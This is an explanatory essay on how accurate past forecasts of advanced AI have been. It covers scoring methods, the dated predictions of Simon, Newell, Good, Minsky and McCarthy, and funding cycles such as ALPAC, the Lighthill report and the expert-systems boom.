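# How accurate past predictions about the arrival and the builders of advanced AI have been

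## What has been predicted about advanced AI, and how a prediction is scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that take intelligence in people, such as playing chess or translating a text. The field got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Almost from the start, its founders and critics have predicted how far it would get, and many of their predictions concern a machine that can do most or all of what a human mind can do. A good number of the predicted dates have now passed, so those predictions can be checked for accuracy.

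Predictions about advanced AI cover three things: when machines will reach some level of ability, who will build them (a lone researcher, a small team, a company or a state), and what resources the work will take, mostly computing power and money. Someone in 1990 might have predicted human-level AI by 2010, built by a university group with a few workstations. Each of those three claims could be wrong even if the others were right, but they aren't independent. If the machine costs billions of dollars to build, a lone researcher can't afford to build it, and the date depends on when somebody is willing to pay.

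### The terms

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will exist. It can be a single year or a set of probabilities for different dates, such as 10% by 2035 and 50% by 2060.

The level of capability in a prediction matters as much as the year. Surveys of AI researchers often use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI at or above human level across most cognitive work. HLMI is harder to reach because it covers every task and adds a condition about cost, so a forecaster can expect AGI many years before HLMI without contradiction. People also define AGI differently. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere reports a colleague's count of at least five different working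 definitions of "human-level AGI". People in the field disagree about whether AGI already exists.

Compute is the computing power used to make or run an AI system. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Sempere points out that chips can do arithmetic at higher or lower precision, and that some people count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation while others count two. Two careful people can therefore report figures that differ by a factor of two for the same machine.

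### How people have tried to build it

For the first few decades of AI, most programs ran on rules that programmers wrote by hand. In a chess program, a person wrote down the legal moves and a formula for scoring positions, and the computer searched through sequences of moves for the best one. This works where somebody can state the rules, but nobody managed to write down rules for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph.

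Expert systems, the commercial version of the same idea, boomed in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used such rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. These systems could do well within their subject but very badly just outside it, and people had to update the rules by hand.

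A neural network is a large web of simple calculating units joined by adjustable numbers. Nobody writes its rules. Instead, the numbers are set by training, in which the computer runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this millions or billions of times. Neural networks date from the 1940s and 1950s and were out of favour for long periods. They became the dominant approach after 2012, when one trained on about a million labelled photographs won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks that learned by predicting the next piece of text.

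The approach a forecaster expected AI to take affects the rest of the forecast. Progress with hand-written rules is limited mainly by insight, and a small, clever group may have plenty of that. Large neural networks require computation for every adjustment made in training, so the main limits are compute and data, which cost money.

### Scoring a forecast

A prediction needs a defined event and a deadline before anyone can score it. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) write in *Forecasting AI Progress* that AI forecasters have most often tried to predict general machine intelligence or HLMI, and that no metric exists for measuring progress towards either. Predictions about builders also need clear definitions. To score the prediction that "a leading lab will do it", someone has to decide which labs are leading, and a list made today may leave out an upstart. Sempere and his fellow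 forecasters instead count a lab as leading if, within the last two years, it has trained a model with at least a hundredth of the compute of the largest training run up to then. This threshold is generous, and applying it requires good records of who trained what.

Ideally the forecast also comes with a probability. The usual way to score one is the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 is the worst possible.

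In a hypothetical case, two forecasters estimate the chance that a computer program will pass a certain national medical exam by the end of 2030. Anna says 10% and Ben says 60%. Lower scores are better. If a program passes, Anna scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If none passes, Anna scores 0.01 and Ben scores 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25 but gives no information about which outcome is more likely.

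Squaring the error encourages honest forecasts. Suppose Anna believes an event has a 10% chance of happening. If she reports a probability f, her expected score is 0.1 × (f − 1)² + 0.9 × f². That is 0.09 if she reports 10%, 0.10 if she reports zero and 0.13 if she reports 30%. She does best by reporting the probability she believes, whatever it is. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

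One event is still weak evidence of whether Anna or Ben is the better forecaster, because things with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten. Only an average over many questions begins to separate skill from luck, and that average also depends on how hard the questions are. Anyone can score well by predicting that the sun will rise. The average therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, which is the score that a simple method, such as always predicting no change, would have earned on the same questions.

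The best long-range example comes from world politics. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast which countries' borders would change. The last forecasts came due in 2022. The table gives average Brier scores for the forecasters and for two baselines. The "base rate" column shows what a person would have scored by giving every country the same probability, equal to the frequency of change that followed, which nobody could have known in advance.

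| Question | Years ahead | "No change" | Base rate | All forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The score of 0.03 on the five-year nuclear questions was worse than the score for predicting "no change", while the score of 0.15 was comfortably better than both baselines. Because lower scores are better, a reader without the middle columns would rank these two performances the wrong way round.

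The results are fairly encouraging for long-range forecasting, but with many caveats, most of which Tetlock and colleagues raise themselves. The samples were tiny, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Specialists did better than the others on nuclear weapons (0.05 against 0.08 at 25 years) but no better on borders. Most importantly, the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and have some history of changing, so that the forecasters had a reasonable chance of predicting them. The arrival of human-level AI has no such history to take a base rate from.

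"No change" is also a misleading baseline for an event that happens once. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. A forecaster who says 2% every year is exactly right, but until the catastrophe arrives, which typically takes about fifty years, this forecaster scores slightly worse than a rival who always says zero. Even after it arrives, the accurate forecaster's Brier score is only slightly better. Over 49 quiet years and the year of the catastrophe, the totals are about 0.98 for the accurate forecaster and 1.00 for the rival. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts every year that advanced AI will not arrive that year scores perfectly until the year it does.

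The logarithmic score is a harsher rule. It equals −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance gets a penalty of 2.3, one who gave it 1% gets 4.6, and one who gave it zero gets an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. Tetlock and colleagues recommend this rule when the concern is that forecasters will dismiss a rare disaster.

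Another simple method is to assume that a trend will continue, and it can be hard to improve on. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and got 1997 as the year a program would overtake the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov that year. But this forecast relied on chess's rating system, which provided both a measure of progress and a target, the champion's rating.

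### Why forecasts over decades are hard to score

In the late 2010s, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts of ten years or more, so its researcher Luke Muehlhauser looked for old ones to check. Muehlhauser (2019) concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that little could be learned from the old forecasting exercises because so few of them could be scored fairly.

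Vague wording was the most basic problem in scoring forecasts. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to check against measurements. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to score, because it came true on some readings and failed on others. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess.

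Even clearly worded predictions were sometimes hard to score. In 1967, one forecaster predicted how many Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. Two sources for the true figure differed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 or over.

Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, or used only words like "likely" and "possibly", which readers interpret very differently. This makes their records hard to judge, because being right half the time is good for someone who claimed to be 50% sure but bad for someone who claimed 90%. There were few baselines for comparison, since hardly anyone at the time had asked ordinary educated people the same questions. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind even the best-known exercises, or their funders, ever went back to check the predictions.

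Open Philanthropy also paid for a new study of more than 400 old forecasts. The contractors read each forecast as a claim about when something would *first* happen. One forecast from 1975 described the equipment that stations for contacting deep-space probes would have in 1985. The stations did have that equipment in 1985, but they had had it since 1972, so the contractors marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. This problem matters for AI because forecasters often don't say whether they mean "X will be true in 2030" or "X will first become true around 2030".

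Some researchers have scored technology forecasts over 20 to 30 years all the same, with a cheerful result. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Their sources ranged from a think-tank report to an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army then judged the statements. A forecast counted as entirely true if, in any technologically advanced country, someone had tested and qualified a complete system, put it on sale or fielded it even as an experiment. Partly true forecasts earned partial credit. The average came to 0.76, where 1 would mean that everything came true. (This is a rate of success, so higher is better, the opposite of a Brier score.)

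Forecasts about information (sensing, command and cyber warfare) scored highest, averaging 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Kott and Perconti note that an earlier study, of predictions made in 1967 for 2000, found much the same, with about 80% right in computing and communications and less than half right elsewhere. That study attributed the success in computing and communications to long, steady trends in capability and cost that people could already see in 1967.

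The 0.76 deserves only limited weight. Kott and Perconti published their assessment two years before the forecasts' deadline. The forecasters had often hedged ("if research on this goes well"), but Kott and Perconti removed the hedges and scored the bare claims, which may well be unfair to the careful forecasters. They had no baseline, so nobody knows what a bright outsider would have scored on the same list. They also could not count the technologies that appeared by 2020 but that no forecaster had mentioned, which they concede is a serious gap.

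Accuracy figures depend on the scoring rule, as a comparison of Kott and Perconti's figure with another study's shows. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues found only 14% of technology forecasts successful at horizons beyond ten years. It counted a forecast as successful only if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's span on either side of the predicted year. If a 1996 forecast predicted a device for 2020 and the device went on sale in 2005, Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks because the device existed by the deadline. The 2013 study would count it as a failure because the device arrived about eight years before the window opened.

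## The founders' forecasts and the charge that AI is always predicted too soon

The case for distrusting every near date for advanced AI starts with the field's founders, who knew more about it than anyone else alive and still predicted machine abilities decades too early. If these errors were just bad luck, at least one founder should have erred the other way, for example by predicting a machine for 1990 that arrived in 1970, but none did. So, the argument goes, expertise doesn't protect a forecaster, and a date from today's leading researchers deserves as much distrust as one from 1957. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) lend this some support in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. After closely studying five well-known predictions, they concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that their judgement about AI timelines is poor.

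### Simon and Newell

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had excellent credentials. With a colleague, J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems, and they later shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. (Operations research applies mathematics to practical planning, such as factory schedules.) He and Newell had prepared the talk together, and it appeared in print as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They made four predictions for the next ten years:

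1. A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs.

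Only the first prediction, about chess, is easy to score. Simon and Newell expected it to come true within ten years, but it took forty. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, after many doublings of computing power (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

Whether the other three came true depends on how one reads words such as "important" and "considerable". Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) counts chess as the only one of the four to have come true six decades later. Simon might have disputed that verdict on music. He told his audience that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting, so a friendly critic could have called the third prediction half fulfilled already. Conversable Economist prints the fourth prediction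 only as far as "qualitative statements", a standard that almost any theory in psychology would meet. The full wording, given by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, is much more demanding.

Simon also made a larger claim in the talk, that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems the human mind had tackled. Given what he expected within ten years, that sounds like a few decades at most, but the phrase is too vague to compute an error from.

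The mathematician Richard Bellman criticized the predictions in a reply, Bellman (1958), *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*. He offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions, and called it irresponsible to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without carefully defining those words. Simon and Newell stood by their predictions then and later. In a 1998 email exchange, Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. The chess prediction is hard to count as a success unless Simon was judging the direction of progress and ignoring the date.

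A second forecast by Simon, from 1960, is quoted even more often. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original texts of many early forecasts, points out that Simon was writing about which jobs people would keep, and that he expected them to keep many. Taken alone, the sentence reads as a failed forecast of human-level AI by 1980.

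Simon argued from comparative advantage, the economist's principle that work should go to whoever is *relatively* best at it. Suppose a machine is ten times as fast as a person at bookkeeping and twice as fast at clearing rubble. While machines are scarce, more gets done if they do the bookkeeping and people clear the rubble. Simon expected people to keep work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving without a set procedure, and services that depend on face-to-face contact. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) writes that the predictions in this essay "hold up remarkably well".

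Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear Simon had anything like HLMI in mind. That seems right, because HLMI includes a condition about cost, and Simon expected people to keep working for economic reasons. But this context is only a partial defence. Comparative advantage applies even when one side is better at everything, so Simon's forecast about jobs is consistent with machines that can do every job. Simon introduced the famous sentence with the word "technologically", and as a claim about what machines would be technically able to do by 1980, it was badly wrong.

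### Good's receding date

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave several dates over the years, which show how his opinion changed. In a 1959 report he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that it would happen within the next hundred years. He thought this more likely than not, but still allowed a sizeable chance that it would take longer.

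In 1962 he made a bolder forecast, describing a machine that researchers could educate like a child and then ask to design a better machine, after which science would develop explosively. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and estimated its cost. In 1965 he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", which could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", was "more probable than not" before the end of the century. By 1970 he put the date at "c. 1994 ± 10".

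In 1962 Good expected the machine in 1978, 16 years away, and in 1970 he expected it in 1994, 24 years away. His forecast moved two years later for every year that passed, which makes it a very good example for anyone who thinks human-level AI is always twenty years away.

The 1965 forecast is a much smaller failure than the others, though, because Good expressed so little confidence. If "more probable than not" meant 55%, his Brier score is 0.30, only slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50%. The 1978 date came with no probability, only a warning that it was a guess.

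### Minsky, and what Life magazine printed

Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was more careful in his technical writing than his reputation suggests. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field he submitted in 1960, he expected intelligent problem-solving machines to strongly influence, and quite possibly dominate, a coming era. But in the next sentence he declined to guess about the future, and he gave no date. In 1961 he went a little further, writing that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33 then and died in 2016, so this was a long deadline, and because he said "may", no outcome could have proved him wrong.

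Minsky made his firm forecast in a textbook, *Computation* (1967). He wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 20 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1987 and 1997. AI researchers in 1997 did not think the problem was substantially solved.

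People most like to quote a different forecast against Minsky, one he denied ever making. In November 1970 Life magazine ran *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to the article, Minsky had said "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months of educating itself it would reach genius level. Darrach wrote that other researchers found this a little wishful, and that many said "give us 15 years".

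There are good reasons to doubt the quotation. Minsky protested as soon as he saw the article and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said the quotation was made up. Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article opens with Darrach watching the robot hunt from room to room for a block and push it off a platform, but Raphael said the laboratory had been changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and had never shown him anything.

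Some of the errors are obvious. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that with the right equipment the robot could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth. Another historian, Daniel Crevier, says it could barely navigate a straight corridor. Darrach also predicted that a chess program would probably "master the masters" in four or five years, but that took about two decades longer.

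The quotation also fits badly with what Minsky had published. He had said "within a generation" in 1967, and by 1970 nothing had happened that would obviously make a careful person cut this to three to eight years. Elsewhere in the same article his colleague Seymour Papert explains that it takes a page of instructions to tell a machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. (If that quotation is genuine, of course.)

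None of this proves what Minsky expected in 1970. He later said he had shared the "realism" of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who held that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky citing this view dates from 1981, after a decade of disappointment had made it easier to hold. No copy of the rebuttal seems to have surfaced either. It is sensible to drop the Life quotation from the evidence and keep the 1967 forecast, which is undisputed and was also wrong.

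### McCarthy, and the people who gave no date

McCarthy's own record is harder to judge. In 1977 a reporter quoted him as saying that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and that "it'll take five to 500 years". A year later he gave the same range for domestic robots. Taken literally, the 1977 range runs from 1982 to 2477. It can't fail in the lifetime of anyone who heard it, and it would not have helped anyone decide what to study or fund. It was probably still a more honest account of what anyone knew than Good's date of 1978 or Simon's estimate of twenty years. McCarthy gave no midpoint, but the geometric mean of his range is 50 years, which would mean 2027.

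McCarthy may well have been more hopeful earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of "building a fully intelligent machine in a decade". Moravec's account is second-hand and dates from 25 years after the event. But McCarthy said in 2006 that AI had turned out harder than the founders thought, and Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's early expectations were close to Simon's and Minsky's.

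The charge is weakest when it attributes the early forecasts to "the experts" as a group. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not address how soon human-level machines would arrive. Someone who expects such a machine within twenty years has more reason to say so than someone who expects little for a century. The surviving dated forecasts could therefore come mostly from optimists even if most researchers were doubtful. Nobody can now tell how large this effect was, because any doubters mostly left no record.

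A few did leave one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took part in the Dartmouth workshop and was as eminent as anyone in the field. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming (programs that work by rules of thumb) within ten or twenty years. But he thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, debated McCarthy and Minsky on a panel in 1961. McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture of computing was almost completely false. Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. (A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast.) "These are nice bets," Pierce replied, "but how long do we have to wait?" He admitted that he was no expert on computers, but his instinct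 was better than McCarthy's or Minsky's.

The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider took a middle position in his influential 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He accepted that machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not be able to do much thinking of military significance until 1980, and said that the period in which people and computers worked as partners might last 10 years or 500.

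### The forecasts side by side

In this table, "firm" means that nobody disputes the forecast's wording and that both the event and the deadline are reasonably clear. If the event still hasn't happened, the error is the number of years between the latest date the forecaster allowed and 2026.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Size of error | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is chess champion | 1967 | Happened in 1997 | 30 years | Firm |
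| Simon and Newell, 1957: important theorem, admired music, psychology as programs | 1967 | Not by 1967 on an ordinary reading | Unclear | Firm wording, vague events |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Has not happened | 46 years so far | Firm wording, disputed meaning |
| Good, 1959: a really useful artificial brain | About 1972–1989 | Not by 1989 | Depends on "useful" | Firm wording, vague event |
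| Good, 1962: machines that set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Has not happened | 48 years so far | Firm, but offered as a guess |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" | 2000 | Has not happened | 26 years so far | Firm, with low confidence |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Has not happened | 22 years so far | Firm |
| Minsky, 1961: machines "may" surpass us | "Our lifetime" | Not by Minsky's death in 2016 | None | Too hedged to score |
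| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | About 1987–1997 | Not by 1997 | Roughly three decades or more | Firm wording, approximate deadline |
| Minsky, in Life, 1970: average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Not by 1978 | At least four decades | Disputed: Minsky denied it |
| Unnamed researchers, in Life, 1970: the same | 1985 | Not by 1985 | Over three decades | Disputed: unreliable article |
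| McCarthy, 1963: a fully intelligent machine | 1973 | Not by 1973 | About five decades or more | Second-hand, from Moravec |
| McCarthy, 1977: "five to 500 years" | 1982–2477 | Still open | None yet | Firm, but too wide to be useful |

Six forecasts remain after excluding those that are disputed, second-hand or too vague to score: the chess forecast, Simon's 1960 forecast, three of Good's dates and the forecast in Minsky's textbook. All six were too early, mostly by decades, so the charge holds against the men who made them. But there are only four of these men, and three of the forecasts came from Good and two from Simon, so this is weak evidence that AI is always predicted too soon.

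### Why early success misled them

The usual explanation is that the founders mistook success on narrow tasks for progress towards general intelligence, and the usual example is chess. In a 1983 book, the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that the young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. The scientists thought they could look for those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else, and then apply them to everything. On this view, a program that played chess at champion level would be most of the way to a general mind. Feigenbaum and McCorduck note that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people play chess badly, which should have raised doubts about this view.

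The early successes were real. Licklider mentioned a program that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and made similar mistakes. In 1957, Simon could point to a program that played a fair game of checkers and another that designed small electric motors to a customer's specification. Programs had got this far within a few years, so it wasn't foolish to expect a great deal from the next ten.

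For each of these tasks, somebody could state exactly what a solution looked like. Simon and Newell built their talk around this distinction. They called a problem "well-structured" if one could state it explicitly in numbers and solve it by a known and practical method, and they said that most of the important decisions executives faced were not well-structured. Their example was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, who is looking for words rather than numbers. They believed that programs using rules of thumb had begun to make progress possible on the messier problems. But most of their examples came from games, proofs and engineering, where the rules and the goal are clear even if the solution is hard to find. Minsky acknowledged in his survey that most of the experimental work so far concerned well-defined problems.

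A 1982 article in Fortune magazine called this mistake the "first-step fallacy". People who commit it see a simple program work and conclude that they have taken one step along the road to a useful thinking machine. The second step usually failed because of the combinatorial explosion, the way possibilities multiply as a problem grows. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves each turn, looking four turns ahead (two for each side) means examining 810,000 sequences, and looking eight turns ahead means more than 650 billion. A program that works well on a small problem may therefore be useless on one that looks only slightly bigger. Danny Hillis, who found MIT's AI laboratory growing very rapidly when he visited as a student in 1974, recalled that within a few years "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

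Skill at chess turned out to be a poor proxy for intelligence. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could not do ordinary office work, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Scientist, criticizes the field for having produced "dumb specialists in small domains", and Minsky was saying much the same by the end of his career.

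The chess story doesn't explain all the founders' errors, though. Good's reasoning in 1962 rested on a guess about how far apart the stages of intelligence lie, not on success at games. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which he described as "totally unable to play draughts". He expected that matching a human baby would then cost many times as much, and matching Isaac Newton a small percentage more.

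The confusion between chess and general intelligence also cannot explain why Simon and Newell were thirty years off on chess itself, a narrow task with fixed rules and an obvious endpoint. They seem to have underestimated how far a program that knew the rudiments was from one that could beat the best player in the world. People who knew the game could see that gap. One of them, in a recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon*, describes reading the articles about the program behind the forecast and laughing, "because I knew too much about chess".

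## What historians conclude from the booms and disappointments

Governments and companies funded AI research partly because they believed forecasts like the founders', and they cut funding when the results fell short. The usual history has two such cycles, each ending in an "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest. Historians disagree about how many winters there were, and about whether researchers had promised their sponsors human-level AI or something much more modest. Many people still treat the cycle as a forecasting rule and expect the present boom to end the same way.

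### Machine translation and ALPAC

Machine translation was an early disappointment. On 7 January 1954, in New York, a team from Georgetown University and IBM used a computer to translate more than sixty Russian sentences into English. In IBM's press release for the event, *701 Translator* (1954), the Georgetown linguist Leon Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation might well be a reality in important areas of several languages.

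The program had a dictionary of 250 words and six rules, and numbered tags on the words determined which rule applied. The Russian for "major general", for example, is *gyeneral mayor*. The dictionary tagged *gyeneral* 21 and *mayor* 110. Whenever the program read a 110, it looked back for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order. Dostert thought that scientific and technical writing in general might take as many as a hundred rules. The small demonstration raised hopes of high-quality automatic translation in the near future (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*).

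The US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation funded machine translation research for about a decade and then asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce, the Bell Labs director who had asked McCarthy and Minsky how long he would have to wait for their bets to succeed. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that nobody had yet produced a useful machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that nobody was about to. When the Georgetown project tried in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct the output, and the corrected version took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary human translation.

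ALPAC cited a test in which people read English translations of Russian documents. Some were done by a human and others by the Air Force's computer system, with and without human correction. The table compares the machine versions with the human translation.

| Subject | Machine version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Uncorrected | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
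| Physics | Corrected | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences | Uncorrected | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences | Corrected | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The corrected translations also cost the Air Force more, at $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $33 from outside translators. There was no shortage of translators, since about 500 were looking for work through the US Employment Service.

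ALPAC put the government's spending at some $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, examined the accounts and estimated that American research on machine translation had probably received closer to $12–13 million. The larger figure seems to include a good deal of computer equipment, and it certainly includes $59,000 for ALPAC itself. Hutchins also faults the committee for printing the output of general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, beside the much more readable sentences of 1954. The 1954 system had been built for those sentences alone, so the comparison put the newer systems at a disadvantage, but it illustrates the committee's point that the 1954 demonstration had been "deceptively encouraging".

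Accounts of what followed the ALPAC report differ. Russell and Norvig write in their textbook that the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Nelson (1967), writing in Science, thought ALPAC might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Hutchins describes a slower decline. Georgetown's funding had already stopped after 1963, and a project at the University of Texas continued until 1975.

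The committee forecast well. It thought that anyone achieving machine translation quickly was very unlikely, but did not claim it was impossible. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that IBM obtained spectacular results with a statistical method in the late 1980s. That was about thirty years after Dostert's deadline.

### The Lighthill report

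Britain's equivalent of ALPAC was one man, the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked him to review AI. He presented his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers. The council published it in 1973 with comments by other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

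Lighthill approved of work on factory automation and computer models that helped psychologists and neurologists. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he was far more dismissive of "pure" research into AI. By a common account, the British government then ended its support for AI research in all but two universities.

The Lighthill report was not an independent test of the field. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave Lighthill an early indication of what it expected. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Haigh, 2023, Communications of the ACM) goes further, saying that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* points out that Lighthill referred to many authors but to no specific papers.

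The optimism Lighthill attacked was also not a consensus among researchers. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Only 27% of them expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50. The founders' optimism had evidently either never spread to the whole field or faded before Lighthill began his review.

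### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation project

During the 1970s many researchers gave up on general problem-solving programs and concentrated on expert systems. The best-known commercial example was R1, also called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned a customer's requirements for a VAX computer into a configuration the factory could build. The first version had 480 rules. By 1986 R1 was saving an estimated $40 million a year, but Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2024) traces the figure to DEC's own boasting and says it also covers a related system.

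Even allowing for some exaggeration, R1 was probably a good investment. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. At $200,000 each per year, a high estimate for the 1980s, they cost DEC less than $12 million a year.

Expert systems were harder for other companies to justify financially. In 1988 DEC had about 40 in use, so it needed roughly one and a half people to maintain each one. The chemical company DuPont had 100 and was saving about $10 million a year, or $100,000 per system. If DuPont's systems had needed as much maintenance as DEC's, wages could have cancelled out the entire saving, though they were probably simpler and needed less. Haigh blames the collapse of the market on maintenance costs, because companies that had bought software to automate expertise had to hire expensive new experts to look after it.

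Governments joined in after 1981, when Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, which Russell and Norvig describe as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The project included chip design and work on letting people use computers in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems, very successfully presented the project to Americans as an economic threat and called for a national programme modelled on the space shuttle programme. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which restored the AI funding cut after Lighthill's report, and European countries set up a joint initiative called ESPRIT.

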